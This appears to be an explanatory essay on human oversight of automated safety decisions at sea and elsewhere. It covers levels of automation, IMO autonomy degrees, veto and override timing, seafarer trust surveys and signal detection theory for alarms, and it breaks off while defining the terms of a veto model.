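# Human Oversight of Automated Final Decisions in Emergency Response at Sea and in Other Safety-Critical Work

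## Who decides in an emergency, the person or the machine

Ships, aircraft and hospitals all use machines that detect danger. Many only sound an alarm. Others propose a response, and some act without waiting for approval, by stopping an engine, inflating an airbag or sending a shock through a failing heart. An *automated final decision* is a safety action that a machine selects and carries out without first getting a person's approval, whether or not a person can stop it. *Human oversight* means the arrangements that let a person monitor, understand, and correct or stop an automated system.

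### One alarm, five arrangements

Suppose the lubricating-oil pressure in a cargo ship's main engine starts to fall at three in the morning. The engine room is empty, as it often is at night on modern ships, and the duty engineer is asleep in a cabin with an alarm panel. Running the engine without oil may wreck its bearings, but stopping it leaves the ship without propulsion, which is a nuisance in open water and can cause a grounding in a narrow channel. Designers can divide the work between engineer and machine in at least five ways.

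Sometimes the machine only warns people of a problem. A sensor detects low pressure and sets off an alarm, and the engineer has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Radar on a ship's bridge works the same way when it sounds an alarm because another vessel is on course to pass too close.

The system may also *recommend* a response, such as starting the standby pump and slowing down. The panel shows this advice next to the alarm, and the engineer chooses whether to follow it. Such a system is a *decision aid*. Aylward (2022), in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, studied one with ships' officers, who had an extra screen on a simulated bridge with advice on avoiding collisions.

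Under an *approval* arrangement, the control system prepares to stop the engine and waits for the engineer to press a button. The semi-automatic defibrillators in railway stations work the same way. The device analyses the heart rhythm and charges itself, but delivers the shock only when the rescuer presses the button.

Under a *veto* arrangement, the panel starts a countdown, and the engine stops when it ends unless the engineer cancels. Some heart patients wear a defibrillator vest that sounds an alarm before it fires, so that a patient who is still conscious can hold off the shock.

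Lastly, the machine may act with *no veto*. An automatic shutdown on a ship, for example, can stop the engine as soon as the pressure crosses a limit, and the engineer finds out afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives airbags and implantable defibrillators as examples of devices that act when a person has no time to intervene.

The defibrillators all do much the same computation to decide whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock, but they differ in who is available to approve it. A bystander using a defibrillator at a railway station is awake and can press a button. The wearer of a defibrillator vest may lose consciousness within seconds, so a vest that waited for approval would fail the patients who need it. Approval and veto can also run on the same hardware, such as an engine shutdown system with one sensor and one pressure limit. If the engineer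 sleeps through the alarm, the engine keeps running when the system needs approval to stop it, but shuts down when the system needs only the absence of a veto.

People who call a system "automatic" often don't distinguish between detecting the danger, choosing the action and carrying it out. When an engineer smells burning and hits the emergency stop, the engineer has detected the danger and chosen the action, and the machinery only carries it out. An oil-pressure alarm only detects the danger. On a remotely controlled ship, every rudder movement may pass through a computer even though a person ashore chooses all the actions.

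An engine shutdown that trips at a fixed pressure follows a limit that a designer set years earlier, and in that sense a person chose to stop the engine. The shutdown still counts as an automated final decision, because nobody who knows where the ship is at the time approves it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing decisions between people and machines since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels of automation were later applied to aircraft, factories and cars. In the version usually reprinted, the person does everything at level one. At levels two to four, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves,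 and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level seven upward it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level seven, only on request at level eight, and only if it decides to at level nine. At level ten it tells the person nothing.

In the engine-room case, where a sensor does the detecting every time, the arrangements and levels match up roughly as follows.

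| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who carries it out | If nobody responds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Engineer | Engineer | Engine runs on | 1 |
| Recommendation | Engineer, with advice | Engineer | Engine runs on | 2–4 |
| Approval | Machine proposes, engineer agrees | Machine | Engine runs on | 5 |
| Veto | Machine, unless the engineer objects | Machine | Engine stops | 6 |
| No veto | Machine | Machine | Engine stops | 7–10 |

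Only the veto and no-veto rows describe automated final decisions. The warning system is rated level one, the lowest, because it gives no help in choosing what to do. That rating is an awkward fit, since monitoring hundreds of temperatures and pressures day and night is a good deal of automation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An engine alarm, for example, has a high level for acquiring information and the lowest level for deciding and acting. Its level for analysis is intermediate if it compares the oil pressure with the engine's speed before it sounds.

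Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted an objective basis for deciding how much to automate. Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer should first consider how it affects the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill, and then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For a ship, an unnecessary shutdown that hardly matters at anchor can be very serious in a channel, so the best level of automation for one engine can change within an hour.

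Critics of the ten levels object to putting human control and computer control at opposite ends of one line. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines a level of automation in the usual way, as reflecting human control "versus" computer control of a task. Shneiderman rejects this opposition, gives each kind of control its own axis, and argues that good designs can score high on both. He also reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

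This seems right for much ordinary design, but less so where decisions must be made in seconds. Shneiderman acknowledges this by placing airbags and pacemakers in a region of high automation and low human control. People can still exercise control before the alarm, however. An engineer who can disarm the shutdown before the ship enters a channel, and rearm it in open water, has considerable control over a machine that allows no veto once armed.

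Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions can differ from real-life observations. The levels are useful for describing designs, but researchers have to observe whether an engineer will use a veto.

### Degrees of ship autonomy

Shipping has a scale of its own. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, needed one when it reviewed how existing treaties would apply to a *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship* (MASS), its term for a ship that can operate to some degree without people on board controlling it. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees:

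- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may at times run unsupervised, with seafarers ready to take control.
- Degree two: people at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

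A place off the ship from which people monitor or control one or more ships is a *remote operations centre*.

The degrees mostly record where the people are. At degrees two and three, a person still decides, but from further away. At degree one, a fully crewed ship can have an engine that shuts itself down without anyone being able to veto it. A ship's degree therefore gives little indication of who decides in an emergency, and much of the automation that matters in an emergency is on crewed ships. Aylward noted in 2022 that degree one remained largely unexplored, while researchers and industry focused on the effects of autonomous ships in general.

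IMO did not intend the degrees of autonomy as a way to classify conventional ships in service, as the marine insurer West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* points out. The voluntary MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, does not use them. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, explains that the Code proceeds by functions and operations. One function may be autonomous while another is under remote control and another still needs a crew, and the mix can change during a voyage. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, says that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, but the definitions in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) include no degrees. They do include a "control action", which may be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. Parasuraman and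 colleagues describe the same four stages.

### Veto, override and the time they need

A *veto* is a person's power to stop an automated action before it takes effect. An *override* is a person's power to cancel or reverse an automated action that has begun. The engineer uses a veto by pressing "cancel" during the countdown, and an override by restarting the engine after it has stopped. A person can do neither with an airbag. Official texts can use these terms more loosely. The Code's definitions include no separate term for a veto, and IMO uses "override" for any takeover of an autonomous or remotely operated function.

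The power to approve or veto is useful only if the *time budget*, the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps, is long enough to use it. Suppose the bearings survive ninety seconds after the pressure starts to fall, and the engine needs ten seconds to stop. The engineer then has eighty seconds to decide. If waking up and reading the panel takes thirty seconds, and finding out whether the pump or only the sensor has failed takes another sixty, the decision comes ten seconds late. Under approval, the engine is lost because it doesn't stop in time. Under veto, the engine stops whether or not stopping was wise, because the engineer had no time to intervene.

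Long uneventful stretches cause a different problem. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described how automation had created more and more jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. When the alarm sounds, someone in such a job has to go from being idle to diagnosing the problem, and that shift uses up some of the time available to respond.

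### When the alarm is wrong

Alarms fail in two ways. A *false alarm* signals a danger that does not exist, such as when a faulty sensor triggers an oil pressure warning although the pressure is fine. A *miss* is a failure to signal a real danger.

The engineer's response to the alarm system has two parts. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, which here means getting out of bed and going below. *Reliance* is not acting or checking when the alarm is silent, which here means sleeping through without a round of the engine room. One can change without the other. After a month of false alarms, an engineer may stop hurrying to the engine room but still sleep soundly, confident that a real loss of pressure would trigger the alarm.

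*Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that need no action. Both false alarms and accurate alarms about trivial matters contribute to it, so a crew can develop it even when every alarm is accurate.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output without enough checking, or to overlook what the system does not flag. An engineer might stop a healthy engine because the panel recommended it, or walk past a gauge showing a rising temperature because no alarm has sounded.

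### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, acceptance is willingness to use it, and reliance, like compliance, is behaviour. Aylward lists acceptance, use, trust and reliance separately among the problems that automation brings to a ship's bridge. Researchers also have practical reasons to measure them separately.

An engineer may think the oil alarm is useless but still go below every time it sounds because company procedure requires it. A log of these responses would show perfect compliance but not the distrust. Another engineer may trust the alarm completely and still make the nightly round, out of habit or because the chief engineer insists. Acceptance can differ from both trust and behaviour. A shipowner may buy a decision aid with enthusiasm while the officers leave it switched off, and a crew that would have refused an automatic shutdown has to sail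 with one if it came with the engine. Workload also matters, since someone dealing with four other alarms may follow a recommendation because they have no time to check it. A high trust score on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how the same people will respond to an alarm at night, and it is also hard to infer what they thought from a record of what they did.

More trust is also not always better. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. If an oil-level alarm is right nine times in ten in calm water but five times in ten when the ship rolls and the oil sloshes in its tank, an engineer with calibrated trust believes it less in bad weather. A study that measures only engineers' overall opinion of the alarm would miss this. Shneiderman similarly prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it.

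### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys record what people say, often about systems they have never used, so they tell us much more about trust and acceptance than about behaviour. Researchers can use theory to work out what a sensible operator would do given certain error rates and consequences, but the conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. They need experiments to establish causes. In an experiment they can raise the number of false alarms and hold everything else fixed, although participants know no ship will sink. Field trials put the system in a real workplace with real stakes, where researchers have less control over what else changes. Operating records can cover thousands of alarms over months or years, but they seldom show why a crew ignored one or whether the danger was real. Accident reports explain single events in more detail than any other source. However,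 investigators take up a case because something went wrong, so there are rarely reports of an engineer cancelling a needless shutdown in time.

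## What operators and the public say about handing over the final decision

The largest survey of seafarers' attitudes to automation was probably one conducted in Norway in 2023. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), worked on it with the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the consultancy Safetec. He and his colleagues also spent nine days aboard highly automated car ferries. Seafarers tended to trust the machines they already had but to doubt that autonomous ships would make the sea safer.

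### Trust in the autopilot, doubt about the autonomous ship

*Increased autonomy of maritime transport* (Aalberg) found that seafarers trusted the automation already on board more than they trusted increased autonomy. They rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and trust averaged 4.08 for existing automation and 2.19 for increased autonomy. A typical statement about existing automation was "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Statements about increased autonomy included "I believe that autonomous (self-driving) vessels will make seafaring safer" and "Increased automation on board will contribute positively to safety".

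The two averages come from different people, so they don't show how one group rated both machines. The 4.08 comes from 2,016 bridge officers, the captains and mates who navigate a ship, and the 2.19 comes from nearly 7,000 seafarers (Aalberg gives both 6,897 and 6,987).

The statements also measure different things. An officer can rely on an autopilot without believing that it makes the voyage safer than hand steering would. An officer who expects autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as crewed ones should disagree that they will make seafaring safer, and that answer counts as low trust. Some of the difference between 4.08 and 2.19 must come from the wording.

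Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* reports that bridge officers had strong doubts of their own, so the scepticism is not just an effect of mixing the groups. The analysis it describes covers 2,016 officers (1,789 Norwegian and 227 international), the same total Aalberg gives in his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026). The article's figure of more than 8,000 participating bridge officers is too high for that analysis.

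Officers with the strongest commitment to their profession were the most sceptical of autonomy. Aalberg found that trust in autonomy was 21 per cent lower for each extra point of commitment. He controlled for age, experience, ship type and several other differences, including how far officers trusted the automation they already had, so a general dislike of machines is an unlikely explanation. But commitment averaged 4.67 out of 5, and around half of the respondents gave the top score for pride in being a seafarer, so the estimate depends largely on small differences among highly committed officers.

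Among the proudest officers, the younger ones trusted autonomy least, contrary to the usual picture of experienced workers resisting new equipment. Aalberg suggests the younger officers may feel they have more to lose. The survey had no questions about job security, so it cannot show whether fear of losing their jobs plays a part.

According to Aalberg, control explains why officers accept autopilots and doubt autonomous ships. They can switch an autopilot on and off as they see fit, whereas they take "autonomy" to mean, in the end, a ship with nobody on board. This explanation is plausible, and it matters for automated final decisions because an off switch lets the officer override the system. But officers also have long experience of autopilots, while there are so few autonomous ships that, as Aalberg warns, opinions of them may rest on rumour. Researchers could test the explanation more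 cleanly by describing the same system to two groups of officers, with an off switch in only one description.

The quoted statements also do not mention automatic engine shutdowns on crewed ships. An officer who takes autonomy to mean a ship with no crew may not have considered these shutdowns when answering.

### What 1,009 officers wrote

About half of the 2,016 officers also wrote about increased autonomy in their own words. Aalberg and his NTNU colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed these 1,009 answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. They arrived at twelve topics, listed here in the same order as in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*. The examples paraphrase officers' comments.

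| | Topic | What an officer wrote, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliability and human control in general | Machines fail, so people must watch them and step in |
| 2 | Effects on important tasks | Who will do the maintenance and evacuate the passengers? |
| 3 | Reliability of the technology | New technology has to be almost free of faults |
| 4 | Human override | Today's sensors are too unreliable to leave unsupervised |
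| 5 | People staying involved | No set of rules covers a completely unforeseen event |
| 6 | Competence and awareness | Crews pay less attention because they expect a warning about everything |
| 7 | Emergencies and crises | How will the ship cope with a total power failure? |
| 8 | Backup systems | Separate systems should check each other |
| 9 | Enough crew | Automation is no excuse for cutting safety staff |
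| 10 | Usable systems and training | Manual operation should be easy |
| 11 | Controlled introduction | Outside experts should assess what companies propose |
| 12 | Different conditions at sea | Will the ship take the bad-weather route in high waves? |

Emergencies come seventh in the Norwegian SciTech News list, but the outlet does not explain the order, so the position may mean nothing. *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels* (2026), a press account of the same study, describes emergencies as the concern that officers raised most often, but gives no count. It is therefore unclear how emergencies rank among the officers' concerns.

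A ranking of topics would be a poor measure of concern about emergencies, because comments about emergencies are spread across several topics. An officer's three sentences about a fire at sea could count toward four of them. The question about evacuating passengers belongs to the second topic and the remark about unforeseen events to the fifth, while demands for backup systems and enough crew are also partly about emergencies.

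Many of these worries are about the work that follows a decision. Even if a computer is right to order an evacuation, someone still has to get several hundred passengers into the rafts. One officer thought ships already had too few people for a crisis. An officer with that view could accept a machine making the final decision and still object to the smaller crew that might come with it. A survey that measures only "trust in autonomy" cannot distinguish objections to the machine's authority from objections to the smaller crew.

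Other answers do concern who decides. Officers wanted people to be able to take manual control when the automation fails. They would presumably accept a machine that acts first if they can correct it, but in the published comments they do not distinguish a veto from an override or say how much time either would need. Someone must also notice the failure before stepping in, and officers doubted that crews would stay alert enough to do so.

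Norwegian SciTech News reports that Aalberg was surprised at how many officers worried most about their own skills. They feared becoming mentally lazy from sitting and watching. The complaint that crews expect a warning about everything is about relying too much on an alarm system when it is silent.

Few of the comments in the table reject automation outright. Most set conditions, such as long trials with crew on board, and Norwegian SciTech News describes most of the thousand answers as constructive. Officers who chose to comment may have held stronger views than those who did not, so the twelve topics are a better guide to what worries officers than to how many share each worry.

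### Advice from an assistant that is always right

A much smaller survey from Belgium also found a fear of losing skill. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) recruited students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who gave their sea experience had more than six years.

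Participants played the master of a ship whose officer of the watch had been slow to call for help. They looked at images of an electronic chart and ship-tracking data, and wrote down what concerned them and what they would do. Then they saw the same situation with the output of a "maritime assistant", which showed its decision and how much speed and rudder had counted towards it. The researchers had no working assistant, so they prepared the output themselves to match the correct decision. They avoided calling the assistant AI in case the term put people off. The first scenario was an ordinary encounter with a clear rule to follow. The second was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

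Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. They generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median 2), but were neutral about statements in its favour (median 3). Trust hardly differed between the two scenarios. Most participants also disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant (median 2).

The participants had little reason to change their decisions, because both they and the assistant mostly made the expected ones. The results therefore don't show that officers ignore such advice. To test whether advice sways officers, researchers would need cases where officer and assistant disagree, with the assistant sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The stable trust is also hard to interpret, because the assistant was equally reliable in both scenarios and even calibrated trust would have stayed the same.

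The researchers found no significant differences in trust by age or experience. But with 66 people across five age groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the age result in the busier scenario was close to significant (p = 0.062). The sample is also self-selected. People who finish a long questionnaire about a maritime assistant may be more curious about such tools than the hundred who gave up, and all the participants came through one academy's network.

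The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants thought the assistant would help an officer build a picture of the traffic or save time for other checks. One expected it to give young officers confidence, while another feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves. Both could be right, since a tool that helps beginners through a watch may also deprive them of practice they need. Participants also worried that faulty sensors and interference with satellite positioning could make the assistant present wrong information as certain.

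Even if this survey were perfect, it would be weak evidence of whether officers would accept a machine that turns the rudder by itself, because it measures trust in a decision aid whose advice they are free to ignore.

### Ferry crews and the automatic stop

Some Norwegian ferry crews already work with a system that stops the ship unless somebody intervenes. On these car ferries, automatic crossing controls course and speed to keep the vessel on a planned route and timetable. It gives no collision warnings and takes no evasive action, so the officer has to keep a full lookout. Near the quay, an alarm prompts the officer to take manual control or, where the ferry has it, to start automatic docking. If the officer does nothing, more alarms follow, and after a certain number the system stops the ferry. The stop is an automated final decision that the officer can veto by taking over.

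*Adopt or adapt?* (Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik, 2023) describes fieldwork on six such ferries, run by two companies on three routes. The researchers interviewed 33 crew members, including 19 bridge officers, and watched them at work and over coffee.

*Does it do the same as we would?* (Aalberg, Holen and colleagues, 2024) found that ferry officers were sceptical of the automated systems at first but came to trust them, and sometimes relied on them too much. They gained trust by using the equipment and seeing whether it handled the ferry as a good seafarer would. This standard is demanding because good seamanship does not always mean following the rulebook. Some captains said they gave way to large cruise ships even when the collision regulations gave the ferry priority, because a ferry can turn more easily and the cruise ship's crew expects it to. A system that always took its right of way would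 therefore not meet these captains' standard, even though it followed the regulations.

Crews liked the systems for practical reasons. One officer said that automatic crossing left both people on the bridge free to concentrate on the lookout. Crews also valued that the ferry would stop without anyone's approval if the officer became acutely ill. The same crews were sceptical of autonomous ships and doubted that machines could handle emergencies well enough. Stopping a ferry when nobody is steering is much simpler than managing a fire, and crews' acceptance seems to depend on what the machine does and who would otherwise do it.

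Officers then found uses for the automatic stop that its designers had not planned. The procedure required them to take over at any alarm, but one captain preferred to wait for the third or fourth because the ferry then glided into the dock more smoothly. He thought all his colleagues did the same. When there was a queue at the quay, other officers deliberately let the alarms run out so that the ferry would stop and hold its position, which spared them constant small manual corrections. They had first tried this on a calm evening. Crews on several shifts described it to Aalberg and colleagues, so the practice had evidently spread.

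In fog this might be the safer choice, because it lets the officer look for other vessels instead of holding the ferry still. But it also turns an emergency measure into a routine one. An officer who ignores three alarms on every crossing gets used to ignoring them, and may take longer to notice when one means something else. Aalberg leaves open whether the crews were adapting sensibly or drifting towards danger. The fieldwork cannot settle the question, because nine days on well-run ferries are unlikely to include the rare event that would show which was happening.

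The ferry officers were paying attention and trusted the machine to stop, but in a ferry's log, unanswered alarms followed by an automatic stop would look like inattention, or perhaps alarm fatigue. A questionnaire could overstate how readily officers respond, because an officer might sincerely agree that people should respond to every alarm and still wait for the fourth.

The crews also had to work out for themselves how to preserve their skills. Only one of the three routes required a formal course before officers used the automatic systems. One ferry captain said the crew had decided that newcomers must master the autopilot, automatic crossing and manual sailing. Another officer worried about taking over after a failure without ever having docked by hand. Officers in the 2023 survey had a similar fear, but the ferry crews had begun to address it.

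### Signallers who leave the automation alone

Few studies compare what operators say about installed automation with how often they intervene in it. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) makes this comparison for British railway signallers, who have worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS) for decades. ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and chooses which train goes first when some are late. It does not indicate which route it will set next, so a signaller who disagrees has to anticipate its choice and then either set a different route first or block ARS on one stretch of track. Signallers rarely switch it off altogether.

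The researchers observed 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and recorded what each was doing every five seconds. On average the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening, though the share spent intervening varied between individuals from 1 to 19 per cent of a session. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I trust ARS" and "I understand how ARS works".

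Balfe and colleagues ranked signallers against others at the same workstation to allow for differences between workplaces. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, while those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. Time spent monitoring was not detectably related to any of the answers. Signallers who trusted the system seem to have intervened less without watching it any less, which is reassuring for human oversight. The longest that any of them spent away from the desk was just under three minutes.

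The evidence linking trust to intervention is thin. The researchers compared eight signallers with five on intervention, and tested every statement for intervention, monitoring and quiet time. With that many tests, they could expect about three differences by chance, and they found nine. Trust may lead people to intervene less, or people who get used to intervening less may see fewer reasons for distrust. One signaller intervened at very different rates in two sessions at the same workstation, although trains were running smoothly both times, so a single session may not reflect a person's habits.

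The researchers had not expected understanding to matter so much to trust, because laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most. They point out that installed safety equipment is already very reliable. If every signaller knows that ARS seldom breaks down, differences in their trust may come from how well each of them can predict what it will do. The same could apply to ships' engineers and automatic shutdowns.

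The comparison with emergencies at sea is limited. Signallers mainly aim to minimise delay, and the observations took place in normal service. They show how experienced people supervise a machine in routine conditions, which matters because most oversight is routine, but they do not show what the same people would do with only seconds to act.

### When waiting for approval is also a risk

Marine professionals outside the bridge have also been surveyed, although about rather different systems. In *37% of marine professionals 'witnessed AI failures'*, written for the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), Andrews (2026) reports on a survey of 130 maritime professionals conducted by the firms Thetius and Marcura. Around 80 per cent believed that AI could improve efficiency, and 37 per cent had personally seen it fail. Only 11 per cent had a formal policy on AI.

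The uses respondents described include sorting email and reading legal documents as well as flagging risky voyage decisions, so the failures were not necessarily dangerous. The 37 per cent is also not a failure rate, because someone who has used AI a thousand times and seen one mistake counts the same as someone who has seen it fail every day. Respondents pointed to unrealistic expectations, too little training and a lack of human oversight, and seldom blamed the technology itself. This suggests that many would keep using AI but with closer supervision.

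Bob Doncom, who chairs IMarEST's special interest group on AI, told Andrews that there may not be time for closer supervision when a ship is about to collide. He is all in favour of keeping a human in the loop, except when "you can't afford the time". Several things may be happening at once, and the crew may be too slow to take them in. He concedes that the machine's answer could be wrong, but says that doing nothing would also be wrong.

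The officers in the Norwegian survey would probably reply that judgement matters most in a collision. Both points can be true. Doncom's argument holds only if there is too little time for a person to decide and the machine would do better than inaction. The officers' objection is strongest when there is time to assess an unusual situation and the machine cannot detect that it is unusual. Asking either side whether they trust "AI" in general would hide what they disagree about. It would be more useful to ask the same officers about a collision thirty seconds away and then about one ten minutes away.

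### The passengers' point of view

Members of the public mostly encounter these systems as passengers, and the surveys of officers did not include them. Officers raised passenger acceptance, among other subjects, in their written answers to Aalberg. Ferry crews also worried that passengers might wonder what the captain was doing up there if the ferry seemed to sail itself. Aalberg expects that society will eventually have to accept ferries with little or no crew, but he has not measured this.

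Passengers and officers may answer differently. An officer who gives up the final decision also gives up control, practice and part of a profession. Passengers never had control and already leave every decision to a stranger on the bridge, so an off switch they cannot reach may reassure them less than it reassures an officer. Passengers share the officers' interest in evacuation, perhaps more keenly. They might readily accept automatic collision avoidance and still want to know who will help them into a lifeboat.

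The two things need separate questions because someone asked only about travelling on an "autonomous ferry" may picture an empty bridge, a computer making the decisions, or a deck with nobody in uniform. A yes or no answer would not show which they had accepted.

### When intervening has a price

How people act at work depends on the terms of that work as well as their attitudes. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration planned to introduce automated ferries, monitored from shore, on the Lavik–Oppedal route from autumn 2026. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (2026) sets out the terms. From 2027, at least 10 per cent of departures, and five consecutive days, must run without human intervention, rising to 80 per cent of departures and 20 consecutive days by 2034. The operator must log every manual override and may face penalties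 of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner for missing the targets.

Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, a professor of interaction design at NTNU, fear that this will make crews slower to take control. They expect crews to act when the danger is clear, but worry about doubtful cases, in which an officer merely feels that something is not right. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but the reasoning is sound, and a person's willingness to act early matters most to oversight in doubtful cases. A late takeover can result in the ferry hitting the quay, while an unnecessary one adds little risk if the officer is in practice.

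The size of the effect should depend on the terms of the target. Crews can intervene on nine departures out of ten and still meet a target of 10 per cent, but on only two out of ten if the target is 80 per cent. The requirement for consecutive days could matter more, because a single intervention near the end would presumably break the run. A captain may have sincerely told the 2023 survey that people must always be ready to take over from a machine. If the same captain noticed an odd vibration, with no alarm, on the nineteenth day of a twenty-day run, they would have a reason to wait that questions about trust would not have revealed.

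## What theory predicts about alarms and human vetoes

A captain who feels an odd vibration may dismiss a real problem or react to a harmless one. An alarm also works from uncertain evidence and can make the same two errors. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of research on how people pick out faint signals in noise, describes these errors. Combined with a calculation of the harm each error causes, it also helps show when a human veto does more harm than good.

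### Sensitivity and threshold

On a ferry's vehicle deck, exhaust fumes and dust cause a smoke detector to show some reading on an ordinary day, and a fire usually causes a higher one. A graph of many readings would have two overlapping humps, one for ordinary conditions and one for fires. They overlap because a smouldering cable can give off less smoke than a lorry's exhaust.

*Sensitivity* is the distance between the humps and measures how well the detector separates fires from ordinary conditions. The *threshold* is the reading at which the alarm sounds. In everyday speech, a "sensitive" alarm is one that goes off easily, which here means that its threshold is low. A better sensor moves the humps apart and can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

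The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of safe checks that set it off. The table shows how moving a single detector's threshold changes the results over a million separate checks, 1,000 of them dangerous. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the detector's readings form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe checks and one for dangerous ones.

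| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (F = 0.05) | 49,950 | 1 | 2% |
| Middle (F = 0.01) | 9,990 | 10 | 9% |
| High (F = 0.001) | 999 | 59 | 49% |

Designers of safety alarms usually choose a low threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and say it causes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work. A low threshold makes sense when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Moving from the high threshold in the table to the middle one prevents 49 misses and adds 8,991 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 183 times as harmful as a false alarm.

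A threshold that suits a warning can be wrong for an automated final decision, even if both use the same sensor. Ruining an engine may well be 183 times as bad as waking an engineer for nothing, but it is much less clear that it is 183 times as bad as stopping a healthy engine in a narrow channel.

Crews sometimes change the trade-off themselves. *FIRESAFE II* (Leroux, Mindykowski and colleagues, 2018), which studied fires on vehicle ferries for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), found that crews on several ships had put filter socks or shields on smoke detectors to reduce false alarms. Crews also generally switch the detectors off during loading and unloading, when exhaust fumes would trigger them. About one in four of 39 reported fires started in port or just after departure.

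### Why most alarms can be false

Let p be the frequency of danger, meaning the share of checks on which the danger is real. True alarms then make up pH of all checks. The remaining checks, 1 − p, are safe, and false alarms make up (1 − p)F of the total. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the share that are true:

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.001, H = 0.99 and F = 0.01, the probability that an alarm is true is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 9 per cent. The detector is right on 99 per cent of both dangerous and safe checks, yet about ten out of eleven alarms are false. There are 999 safe checks for every dangerous one, so a 1 per cent error rate on the safe checks produces more false alarms than there are true ones.

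The frequency of danger also matters when applying laboratory results to ships. Wiczorek and Meyer simulated two alarm systems in a task where half of all items were faulty, and 90 per cent of the better system's alarms were correct. If only one item in a thousand had been faulty, fewer than 1 per cent of that system's alarms would have been correct.

Serious fires on ferries are much rarer than faulty items in an experiment. Leroux and colleagues counted 37 fires on vehicle decks in 7,001 ship-years, or about one fire for every 190 years that a ship is in service. If the detectors caught every fire and gave one false alarm a month on each ship, only about one alarm in 2,300 would be real. The false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the share of real alarms is probably higher because crews put out some small fires that never enter an accident database.

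Experiments have measured the *cry wolf* effect, in which false alarms weaken people's response. But a low share of true alarms does not by itself justify ignoring them. Suppose an alarm is right 9 per cent of the time, and missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip to the engine room. Measured in wasted trips, the expected loss is 4.5 from ignoring the alarm and 0.91 from responding. An engineer who ignores it is therefore making a poor decision, even though the alarm will usually turn out to be false.

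### When a veto reduces harm

Now suppose that the machine acts on its own alarm, and that its designer is considering a countdown during which a person can veto the action. Five quantities matter besides p, H and F:

- C is the cost of a needless action.
- M is the cost of failing to act on a real danger.
- d is the loss from delay when the danger is real and the action goes ahead after the countdown.
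- a is the share of false activations that the person vetoes.
- b is the share of true activations that the person wrongly vetoes.

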